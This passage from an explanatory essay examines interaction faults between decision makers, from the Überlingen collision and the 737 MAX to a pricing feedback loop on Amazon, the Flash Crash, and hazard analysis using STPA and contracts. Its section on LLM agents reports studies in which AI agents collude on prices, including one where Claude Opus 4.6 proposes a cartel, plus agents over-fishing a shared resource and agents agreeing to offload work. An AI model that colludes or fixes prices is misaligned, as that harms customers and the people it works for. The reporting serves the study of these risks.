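The controller, though, gave his command a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. The BFU lists his failure to notice the conflict in time as an immediate cause, along with the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advisory. The first systemic cause it lists is that aviation authorities had introduced TCAS without properly fitting it into the rest of the system, and their rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. This was an interaction fault between TCAS and air traffic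 control, and it had no effect when their instructions agreed or only one of them gave an instruction.

### Which command should win?

Not every priority rule would have prevented the collision, even if everyone had followed it. Under the rule "obey the controller when he and TCAS disagree", the Tupolev's crew would have followed the controller and descended. The Boeing's crew, who had no instruction from the controller, would have followed TCAS and also descended, so the aircraft would still have collided.

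"Obey TCAS" works better as a rule because TCAS gives the two crews coordinated instructions. It also leaves the decision to the crew, the only party who receives both commands. The controller cannot defer to an advisory he has not heard about. The BFU argued that the rules should allow only one response, because pilots have no better basis for a decision than TCAS in the seconds that remain.

Aviation adopted that rule for resolution advisories (RAs). According to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots "shall follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with an air traffic control instruction. They must also notify the controller immediately if the RA requires them to deviate from the instruction.

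### Teaching TCAS to change its mind

Engineers also changed TCAS to cope with crews who break the rule. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could already reverse an advisory, for instance by telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending. It did so only if all of these conditions held:

- the predicted vertical distance at the closest approach was greater in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet
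- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction
- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory
- at least 4 seconds remained

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. But the two aircraft over Überlingen descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, so the program could not issue the reversal that would have separated them.

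Engineers knew about this weakness before the accident. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates Europe's air traffic management, dates a proposed change to the reversal logic to 2000. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided near Yaizu after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the flawed reversal logic as a contributory factor both there and at Überlingen. According to the pilots' federation IFALPA, version 7.0 failed to reverse in up to seven cases a year.

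Version 7.1 detects that the other aircraft is not complying and can reverse the advisory even when the two aircraft stay within 100 feet. According to the FAA, it also replaced the announcement "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off" to make it clearer that the crew should reduce their rate of climb or descent. Some crews had misunderstood the old announcement and done the opposite. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 and a newer family of systems, ACAS X, as the only ones that meet Europe's requirement.

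### How often crews comply

A priority rule works only if every party knows it and acts on it, and many crews still do not. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours over Europe to check how pilots responded to advisories. They classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, the crew either did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, gives the share that flew the opposite way as 34 per cent.

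Part of the problem is that crews respond slowly. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Twelve seconds is also a third of the time the crews over Überlingen had.

These rates matter more when safety depends on both crews complying. If two crews each complied 38 per cent of the time, independently, both would comply in only 14 per cent of encounters. In another 26 per cent, one crew would comply while the other did the opposite of what its advisory said, as at Überlingen. If two thirds of crews complied, as at 12 seconds, both would comply in a little under half of encounters. These figures are only illustrative, since many advisories involve one equipped aircraft, and crews in the same encounter see the same weather and traffic, so their responses may not be independent.

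A priority rule can endanger the people who follow it if others do not, because a crew that obeys relies on the other crew to obey too. The Boeing's crew descended as the rule required and collided with an aircraft whose crew had not followed it.

*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* states that the study did not examine why pilots disobeyed advisories. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary, so the radar figures do not measure how often pilots choose a controller's instruction over the advisory. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL found cases in which an incorrect response greatly reduced the separation between aircraft, but too few for a statistically significant conclusion about safety.

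A crew can follow a TCAS instruction only if the system gives one. The study recorded about 50 aircraft a day flying for longer than permitted with TCAS in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no instructions for avoiding a collision.

### Features that work alone and clash together

A conflict between two programs should be easier to settle than one between a program and a crew, because software can follow a priority rule every time. The difficulty is noticing that a rule is needed. Telephone engineers met this problem when companies began adding optional services, called features, to their exchanges, and they named it the feature interaction problem.

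Call waiting plays a tone when someone rings a subscriber who is already on the phone. Call forwarding on busy sends that caller to another number. Each feature does what the subscriber wants on its own. With both switched on, a second call triggers both, and the exchange cannot both hold the caller on the line and forward the call. The phone company has to decide which feature takes priority.

Giving one feature priority over another does not settle every conflict. Suppose Ann blocks calls from her phone to an expensive number, and Ben forwards his calls to that same number. When Ann rings Ben, her blocking feature checks only the number she dialled and lets the call through. Ben's phone then forwards it to the number she blocked. Both features met their specifications, and choosing which should take precedence means deciding whether Ann's wish or Ben's matters more.

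Cars have similar problems because many functions share the same brakes, engine and locks. For example, one function might lock the doors whenever the wheels turn faster than 15 kilometres an hour, and another might unlock them when the airbags inflate. If a car came to rest after a crash with its driven wheels off the ground and still spinning above that speed, the second function could unlock the doors and the first could then lock them again with the passengers inside.

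The engineers may never have chosen which function takes priority. But if the locks act on whichever command arrives last, a function that keeps repeating its command effectively takes priority over one that sends it once. A safer design would keep the doors unlocked after a crash until someone resets the system.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of features. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and 40 make 780. Some conflicts appear only when three features are active together, and 20 features make 1,140 groups of three. Engineers who test each feature separately will miss all of these conflicts, just as separate tests of the rover and its operator missed the clash over silence.

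### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the feature examples and over Überlingen, each command made sense by itself. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are harder to classify because one of the two decision makers was acting on a false reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The two decision makers were the pilots and a program called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could move the stabiliser the other way with a switch on the control column. This interrupted MCAS, but MCAS started again if the reading was still high five seconds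 after they released the switch.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the program's nose-down commands more than 20 times. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The Überlingen test gives a different result here. The aircraft would have dived sooner without the pilots' commands, but it could have kept flying without those of MCAS. Another crew had shown this the evening before, when they flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. Only the MCAS commands had to be removed, so the two sets of instructions were not equally good.

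This points to an internal fault. An engineer could have seen, without studying any pilot, that a program able to push the nose down repeatedly should not depend on one sensor. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the missing comparison between sensors was a vulnerability because it let an external fault, the false reading, cause harm.

There is also a good case for an interaction fault, because MCAS was safe only with a pilot who understood it, and Boeing had not given pilots what they needed to understand it. Boeing had accepted the design partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and switch off the motor. But before the first crash, its manuals for pilots did not explain MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. US investigators at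 the NTSB later criticised Boeing for testing pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

The second crash suggests that better information would not have been enough. Boeing had by then told airlines about the problem, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

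If one fault has to be called decisive, the reliance on a single sensor is the best candidate. Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, while explaining MCAS to pilots might have prevented only the first. But searching for one decisive fault can end an inquiry too early. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most useful accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved.

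The fixes that US regulators approved in November 2020 addressed both faults. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree too much, which removes the internal fault. The other main changes affect how it interacts with the pilots. Pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling on the column, and it acts only once each time the nose rises too high, so their corrections no longer trigger another push.

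## Feedback loops between automated decision makers

Before Boeing changed MCAS, each correction by the pilots allowed the program to push the nose down again, which required another correction. Two programs can form a similar feedback loop when each one's response changes what the other does next. This can happen even if both programs handle each other's messages correctly, follow their own rules and control separate processes. The loop is an interaction fault when the repeated responses lead to a harmful state that neither program's rules would produce alone.

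### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the page and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed a margin because it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

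Let P_n be profnath's price in round n, and B_n bordeebook's. Then

B_n = 1.270589 × P_n

P_{n+1} = 0.9983 × B_n = 0.9983 × 1.270589 × P_n ≈ 1.2684 × P_n

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 26.8 per cent, which doubles them in just under three rounds. Starting from the first price Eisen saw, the formula closely reproduces the later ones:

| Round | profnath (calculated) | bordeebook (calculated) | bordeebook (seen by Eisen) |
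|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 | about $400,000 above profnath |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $18,651,736 | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

Eisen writes that a day after his first visit the two prices were nearly $2.8 million and within $5,000 of each other, but by the formula, profnath must have changed its price twice by then. Either profnath changed its price more than once a day at first, or Eisen's visits were further apart than he remembered.

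The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath had noticed the problem. Resetting the prices did not repair the fault, because under the same rules profnath's price would have passed $1.7 million again after 41 more rounds.

Neither multiplier is wrong by itself. If bordeebook had based its prices on the cost of its books, profnath's multiplier of 0.9983 would only have made profnath slightly cheaper. Eisen also points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A programmer could find this vulnerability by examining one program alone. A cap of $200 on profnath's price would have stopped bordeebook at about $254, but the loop would still have pushed both prices up to those limits.

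### When a loop settles down

Suppose that one program sets x and another sets y, and each responds to the other's latest value:

y = b × x + d

new x = a × y + c

Here *a* and *b* measure how strongly each program responds, while *c* and *d* are the parts that don't depend on the other program, such as a seller's costs. An equilibrium is a pair of values at which neither program makes a change. If x starts at a distance e from its equilibrium, one round multiplies that distance by *ab*, and after n rounds it is (*ab*)ⁿ × e. The distance shrinks to nothing only if

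|*ab*| < 1

For the booksellers, *ab* was 1.2684 and both *c* and *d* were zero. With *c* and *d* at zero, the only equilibrium is a price of zero, so a smaller product would not have given a sensible price either. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1 per cent, for example, *ab* is 0.98 and their prices halve about every 35 rounds.

For prices to settle at a sensible level, the product *ab* must be below 1 and at least one seller's formula must include a fixed dollar amount. If profnath had charged $40 plus half of bordeebook's price, *ab* would have been about 0.635 and profnath's price would have settled at about $110. If someone then typed in a price $1,000 too high, the error would shrink to $635 after one round and to less than $11 after ten.

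The product *ab* is negative when one program raises its value in response to an increase and the other lowers its value. At *ab* = −1.2, the values swing from one side of the equilibrium to the other, and each swing is 20 per cent larger than the last. With three or more programs, engineers put all the responses in a matrix. The loop settles if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Most real rules aren't linear, so these conditions apply only to small disturbances near an equilibrium.

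Someone testing only profnath's program knows *a* but not *b*, and so can't calculate the product. A partial solution is for every seller's program to respond to a rival's price change with a smaller change of its own. The product for any two programs is then below 1, even if neither seller knows the other's rule. Profnath's program barely met that standard, and bordeebook's did not.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

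The kind of loop that raised the book's price can also make share prices fall. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

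Worries about European debt had already made traders nervous. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., the value of standing offers to buy it had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

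High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold few positions for long, were probably the first buyers. They soon resold, often to each other. Those resales raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

The stability condition gives a rough idea of how strong this loop had to be. Let V be the volume traded each minute for other reasons, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, including its own sale. Then

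next minute's sales = 0.09 × (V + *m* × this minute's sales)

The program's sales level off if 0.09*m* is below 1, where *m* is the number of times each contract changes hands within a minute. They would therefore grow without limit only if *m* were more than about 11. At *m* = 5, resales would speed up the program, but its sales would level off at about 1.8 times what they would be without the feedback loop.

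Falling prices created another loop because some traders sold to limit their losses and others stopped buying, which pushed prices down further. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini fell about 3 per cent. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

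At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to rise, but the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The fund's program read the trading volume correctly but used it as a measure of how much the market could absorb. The regulators concluded that this measure is unreliable when prices are volatile. In this respect the loop resembled a semantic mismatch, because the program's rule gave the wrong meaning to an accurate number.

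### How much did automated traders cause?

Three later papers, all titled *The Flash Crash*, examine the causes with more detailed data. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, whose combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. As prices fell, the relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings did not differ significantly from that on the earlier days.

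This makes it unlikely that the high-frequency programs malfunctioned, but they may still have contributed to the crash, because a program in a feedback loop can do harm by following its usual rule in unusual conditions. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a significant further drop in price, while slower market makers kept what they had bought. The researchers draw no causal conclusion from the relationship between holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

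The fund's sale was much larger. According to the regulators, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales would have been roughly 45,000, less than the purchases, although some buyers may have bought only because the price was falling. The fund is therefore more likely than the high-frequency traders to have started the crash, though the traders may have made prices fall faster in its last seconds.

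Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found that the data fit the regulators' explanation. They also tested the US government's later accusation that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders he intended to cancel. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because his orders were far from the market price and such orders had little or no relationship to later price movements.

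Aldrich and colleagues also found that public reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 became increasingly delayed from about the time the crash started, so traders were seeing older and older prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. If traders withdrew because of the old prices, part of the crash was a temporal mismatch rather than a loop in which everyone read the signals correctly. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the regulators did not believe that data delays were the primary cause.

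Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found suggestive evidence of a different problem. Traders normally keep prices in different markets in line by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. If this trading breaks down, a large seller has to rely on buyers in a single market. According to *HFTs and Flash Events*, Menkveld and Yueshen attribute the crash to interaction between market participants, not to the mutual fund alone.

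None of these studies can divide the blame precisely, because nobody can rerun the day without the fund or the high-frequency traders, and researchers don't have access to the rules the trading programs used.

### What a circuit breaker does

A circuit breaker stops or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast. The CME's version guards against a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. In 2010, the circuit breaker paused trading in the E-mini if such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points, or a little over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a single price at which trading restarted.

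CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders supply the missing orders. The timing supports this, but the label on late trade reports appeared shortly after the pause. Aldrich and colleagues therefore leave open whether the pause, the label or both led to the recovery.

A pause interrupts a loop without changing *ab*. If Amazon had frozen the two booksellers' prices for a week, the climb would have resumed as soon as the freeze ended. A pause works when people or programs outside the loop act during it, for example when an investor notices that shares have become cheap and places an order.

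Pauses meant as safeguards can also cause interaction faults. On 6 May, many trading firms' systems halted themselves when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could check what was happening. Each halt was prudent on its own, but together they removed many of the buyers for individual shares. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40, some of them for a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

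A threshold that everyone knows can also make traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of those days trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the scheme. Other factors were also pushing Chinese shares down that week, so it is hard to tell how much the limits added to the fall.

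A circuit breaker stops trading whether a feedback loop or bad news caused the price to fall. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges began a trial in which trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. If a company really has lost a tenth of its value, the pause delays a correct price and prevents shareholders from selling. The SEC also considered blocking only trades outside a price band. This would interfere less with normal trading, but an investor who needed to sell couldn't if no buyer would pay a price within the band.

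### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' loop kept driving prices up and probably lost both of them sales. Other pricing programs can form a loop that stabilizes and makes money for both owners. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each possible price, given the previous period's prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

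The researchers measured the outcome by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the most the sellers could earn together:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (maximum joint profit − competitive profit)

Δ measures where the sellers' earnings fall between full competition (0) and perfect collusion (1). With two sellers, it was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If each seller would earn $100 under full competition and $150 under perfect collusion, a Δ in that range means they would each earn between $135 and $145.

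The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and over the next several periods both prices returned to about their earlier level. This loop meets the stability condition because the disturbance dies away. An engineer can use that condition to determine whether prices will settle, but not whether customers will be better off when they do.

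A common objection is that the programs learned slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of periods, and even at one price change a minute, 500,000 periods take almost a year. Owners could train their programs in a simulation first, but the real rivals and customers would differ from the simulated ones.

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar simulated market for 300 periods. They told the agents to seek high long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices rose above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. A seller could therefore raise prices through harmless-looking wording in its instructions.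 GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may behave differently.

There is also evidence from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins didn't change if one of them adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with programs learning to avoid price competition. Because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, they couldn't examine the programs themselves.

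These cases fit the definition of an interaction fault poorly. In the desert example, the rover and its operator shared the requirement that the rover make only approved drives, and the accident violated it. Two petrol stations share no requirement that prices be low. Each station's program does what its owner bought it for, so neither owner has a complaint. It is the customers, or a regulator acting for them, who require low prices.

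Competition law in the United States and Europe generally prohibits agreements between competitors, or coordination that amounts to an agreement, but not high prices that competitors set independently. If two pricing programs settle on high prices without communicating, a court may find that nobody broke the law.

The result can reasonably be called an interaction fault if the system is the market and its purpose includes competitive prices. Absurd prices sold no books, so the booksellers had a reason to repair their programs. But when two pricing programs succeed, their owners have a reason to leave them alone. Any repair then has to come from someone else, who needs evidence from both programs.

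### Groups of LLM agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the German petrol market as a case of collusion, one of its three types of failure between AI systems. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense. Feedback loops fall under "destabilising dynamics", which the report lists separately as a factor that can contribute to any of the three types.

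A fishing simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), is an example of conflict. Five LLM agents shared a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to the lake's limit. If each agent took 10 tonnes, the stock would return to 100 every month. If each took 12, it would fall to 80 after one month and 40 after two, too little for everyone's catch in the third. The agents could talk between catches, but most of the models tested, which are now older ones, emptied the lake, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Two extra tonnes look harmless to the agent that takes them, but the damage depends on what the others take.

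Agents that coordinate may settle on something nobody chose. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random from a group. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained if they picked the same one. Agents remembered only their own recent encounters and had no view of the group, yet the groups settled on a shared name. Some names won far more often than chance would predict, even when agents without any history had shown no preference between them. In those cases, testing agents one at a time would have revealed no bias, because the bias developed through repeated encounters.

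The researchers also added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to it. The number required varied greatly between models, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. The task was also much simpler than most work people give to agents, because the agents only had to choose one word and there was no penalty for any particular choice.

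A feedback loop can also start from a preference shared by all the agents on one side of a market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. If businesses learn this, each has a reason to reply faster than the others and spend less time on the offer. The experiment measured the shopping agents' preference but didn't measure whether businesses would start competing on speed because of it.

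Agents can also agree openly to fix prices. In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and let them email each other. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its three competitors, including $2.50 for standard items, and they raised their prices. The agents had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, so the run shows that a model can organise a cartel under such pressure, but not how often one would in a real business. Unlike the Q-learning experiments, this run involved an explicit agreement, which would be illegal between real companies in most countries.

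Collusion is easier to classify as a fault when the agents are supposed to work toward the same goal. *Colosseum* (2026) proposes an audit for this situation. Suppose three agents divide up a company's repair work, and two of them agree to pass every difficult job to the third. Those two finish their own lists sooner, but the work as a whole takes longer. The company wanted all the repairs done quickly, so the agreement clearly violates the company's requirement.

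## Finding interaction faults before use and containing them in operation

Most interaction faults escape tests of one party at a time, because the harm appears only when the parties meet. A company that tested its three repair agents separately would never see two of them agree to pass the difficult jobs to the third. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the coast of Washington State, where a car rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. A mechanic could have tested the cars in a garage without finding a defect, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off. The rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

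Leveson and Thomas also set out when engineers can safely study parts separately and combine the results. Each part must work independently and behave the same alone as in the whole system. The system can't contain feedback loops like the one between the Amazon booksellers. Engineers must also be able to examine the interactions two at a time, which would miss phone features that clash only when three are combined.

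Testing the parties together is better, but it can still miss rare failures. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that p is below 1 in 1,000. The Remote Agent team had done about 3,000 runs before the timing bug appeared in flight. This bound also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. So engineers also search for interaction faults on paper, and they build defences against the ones they miss.

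### Hazard analysis with STPA

Two older techniques focus on failures. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) notes that both STPA and fault tree analysis produce scenarios leading to an accident, but that STPA also includes scenarios in which nothing fails.

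STPA has four steps, which an analyst could apply to the invented Mars rover like this:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as losing the rover. She then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the rover drives over ground the operator hasn't approved. Hazards shouldn't name a component, because "brake failure" would limit the search to broken brakes.
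2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who commands whom and what each learns in return. The operator sends "go", "hold" and "stop" to the rover's software and receives a planned route. The software commands the wheels and receives the rover's position.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** She works out why each unsafe action might happen.

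There are four types of unsafe control action in the third step. For the software's command to start driving, they might be:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The operator approves a drive into sunlight, but the rover stays in the shade until its battery dies |
| The command is given | The rover starts while the operator is still studying the route |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The rover starts an approved drive before it has folded its arm |
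| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The rover drives past the end of the approved route |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that the fourth step has two parts. The first covers how a controller could issue an unsafe command, and the second covers how the receiver could fail to carry out a safe one properly. In the second row of the table, the rover starts too soon because its software treats 60 seconds of silence as the operator's approval of the route, while the operator thinks silence means "hold". An analyst who has to write down both interpretations will probably notice the conflict. In the second part, she might find that the operator's "stop" can wait in a queue while the rover's software finishes another job.

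Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that there is no fifth way for a command to be unsafe. An analyst's table can still be incomplete, because each type covers any number of situations and she may overlook some, such as the battery case in the first row.

STPA is also a worst-case method. The analyst includes an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it. This is sensible because safeguards fail too, but it produces a long list without probabilities, so the analyst can rank the entries by the losses they lead to but not by their likely frequency.

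A team short of time can start with the situations where people are most likely to make mistakes. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe commands by people were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

### Several decision makers at once

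The table above covers one command at a time, but the danger over Überlingen came from two commands together. Either aircraft could have descended safely by itself, so an analyst who examined "descend" for the Boeing alone could easily have judged it safe.

Two of Leveson's doctoral students extended STPA to such cases. Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) added steps for examining how decision makers coordinate, with a guide to four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) provided a framework for describing how controllers work together, for instance by changing roles or helping each other. In his thesis, Kopeikin (2024) turned this framework into STPA-Teaming, a method for finding unsafe combinations of commands, including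 those caused by gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

The number of combinations to analyze grows quickly. If n decision makers can each give or withhold k commands, there are 2ⁿᵏ combinations at any moment. Two decision makers with three commands each have 64, and four with five each have more than a million. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the number manageable by working at a more abstract level. For example, if ten drones can each decide to land on the same pad, there are 1,024 combinations, but an analyst can begin with three cases: no drone lands, one lands, or several do. She needs to know which drones are involved only if that affects the danger.

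Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of it had missed. Johnson compared his method with an official hazard analysis for bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil operations, and also found more. These results are encouraging, but each researcher was testing his own method, and a second careful analysis of the same system might have found something new with any method.

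The extended methods have had some use outside the theses. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies Johnson's version to a Norwegian defence programme in which operators flew several drones at once. Observers had seen unclear roles, poor communication, and differing intentions between people and drones. The analysts tried to trace these problems through the control structure.

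### Contracts between components

STPA relies on an analyst to notice clashes, whereas assume-guarantee contracts allow a program to find some of them. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a party assumes about the others and G is what it guarantees. A party keeps its contract if it delivers G whenever the others satisfy A.

In the silence example, the contracts would be:

| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
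|---|---|---|
| **Rover** | A_R: if the operator is silent for 60 seconds, she has approved the route | G_R: it starts only after "go" or 60 seconds of silence |
| **Operator** | A_O: the rover never starts before "go" | G_O: she sends "go" only for a route she has approved |

The two contracts fit together if each party's guarantee implies the other's assumption:

G_O ⇒ A_R and G_R ⇒ A_O

Both conditions fail here. G_O allows the operator to stay silent for 90 seconds and then send "stop", which contradicts A_R. G_R allows the rover to start after 60 seconds, which contradicts A_O. A checking program could print either sequence as a counterexample.

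The opposite clash is harder to catch. If the rover waits for "go" while the operator thinks silence is enough, the rover never drives without approval, but it doesn't move either. Checking only for the forbidden events listed in the contracts would miss this fault. The operator's contract also has to include the assumption that the rover starts once she has been silent for a minute. Engineers call a rule that something bad never happens a safety property, and a rule that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

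Contracts can also become circular. If the rover has to meet its guarantee only when the operator does, and the operator only when the rover does, both could fail and each failure would excuse the other. The usual solution for safety properties is to require each party to keep its guarantee until after the other has broken its own, so that neither can be the first to break one.

Comparing contracts reveals a clash only if someone has written down the assumption behind it. The rover's programmers may have found the meaning of silence too obvious to mention. The check compares documents, not behaviour, so it would have passed Mars Climate Orbiter, whose interface document specified the right unit. Someone still had to test whether SM_FORCES followed that document. Nobody can prove that a person or a language model will keep a guarantee, so the other party's software should check its assumptions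 about them while the system is running.

### Failure modes for each exchange

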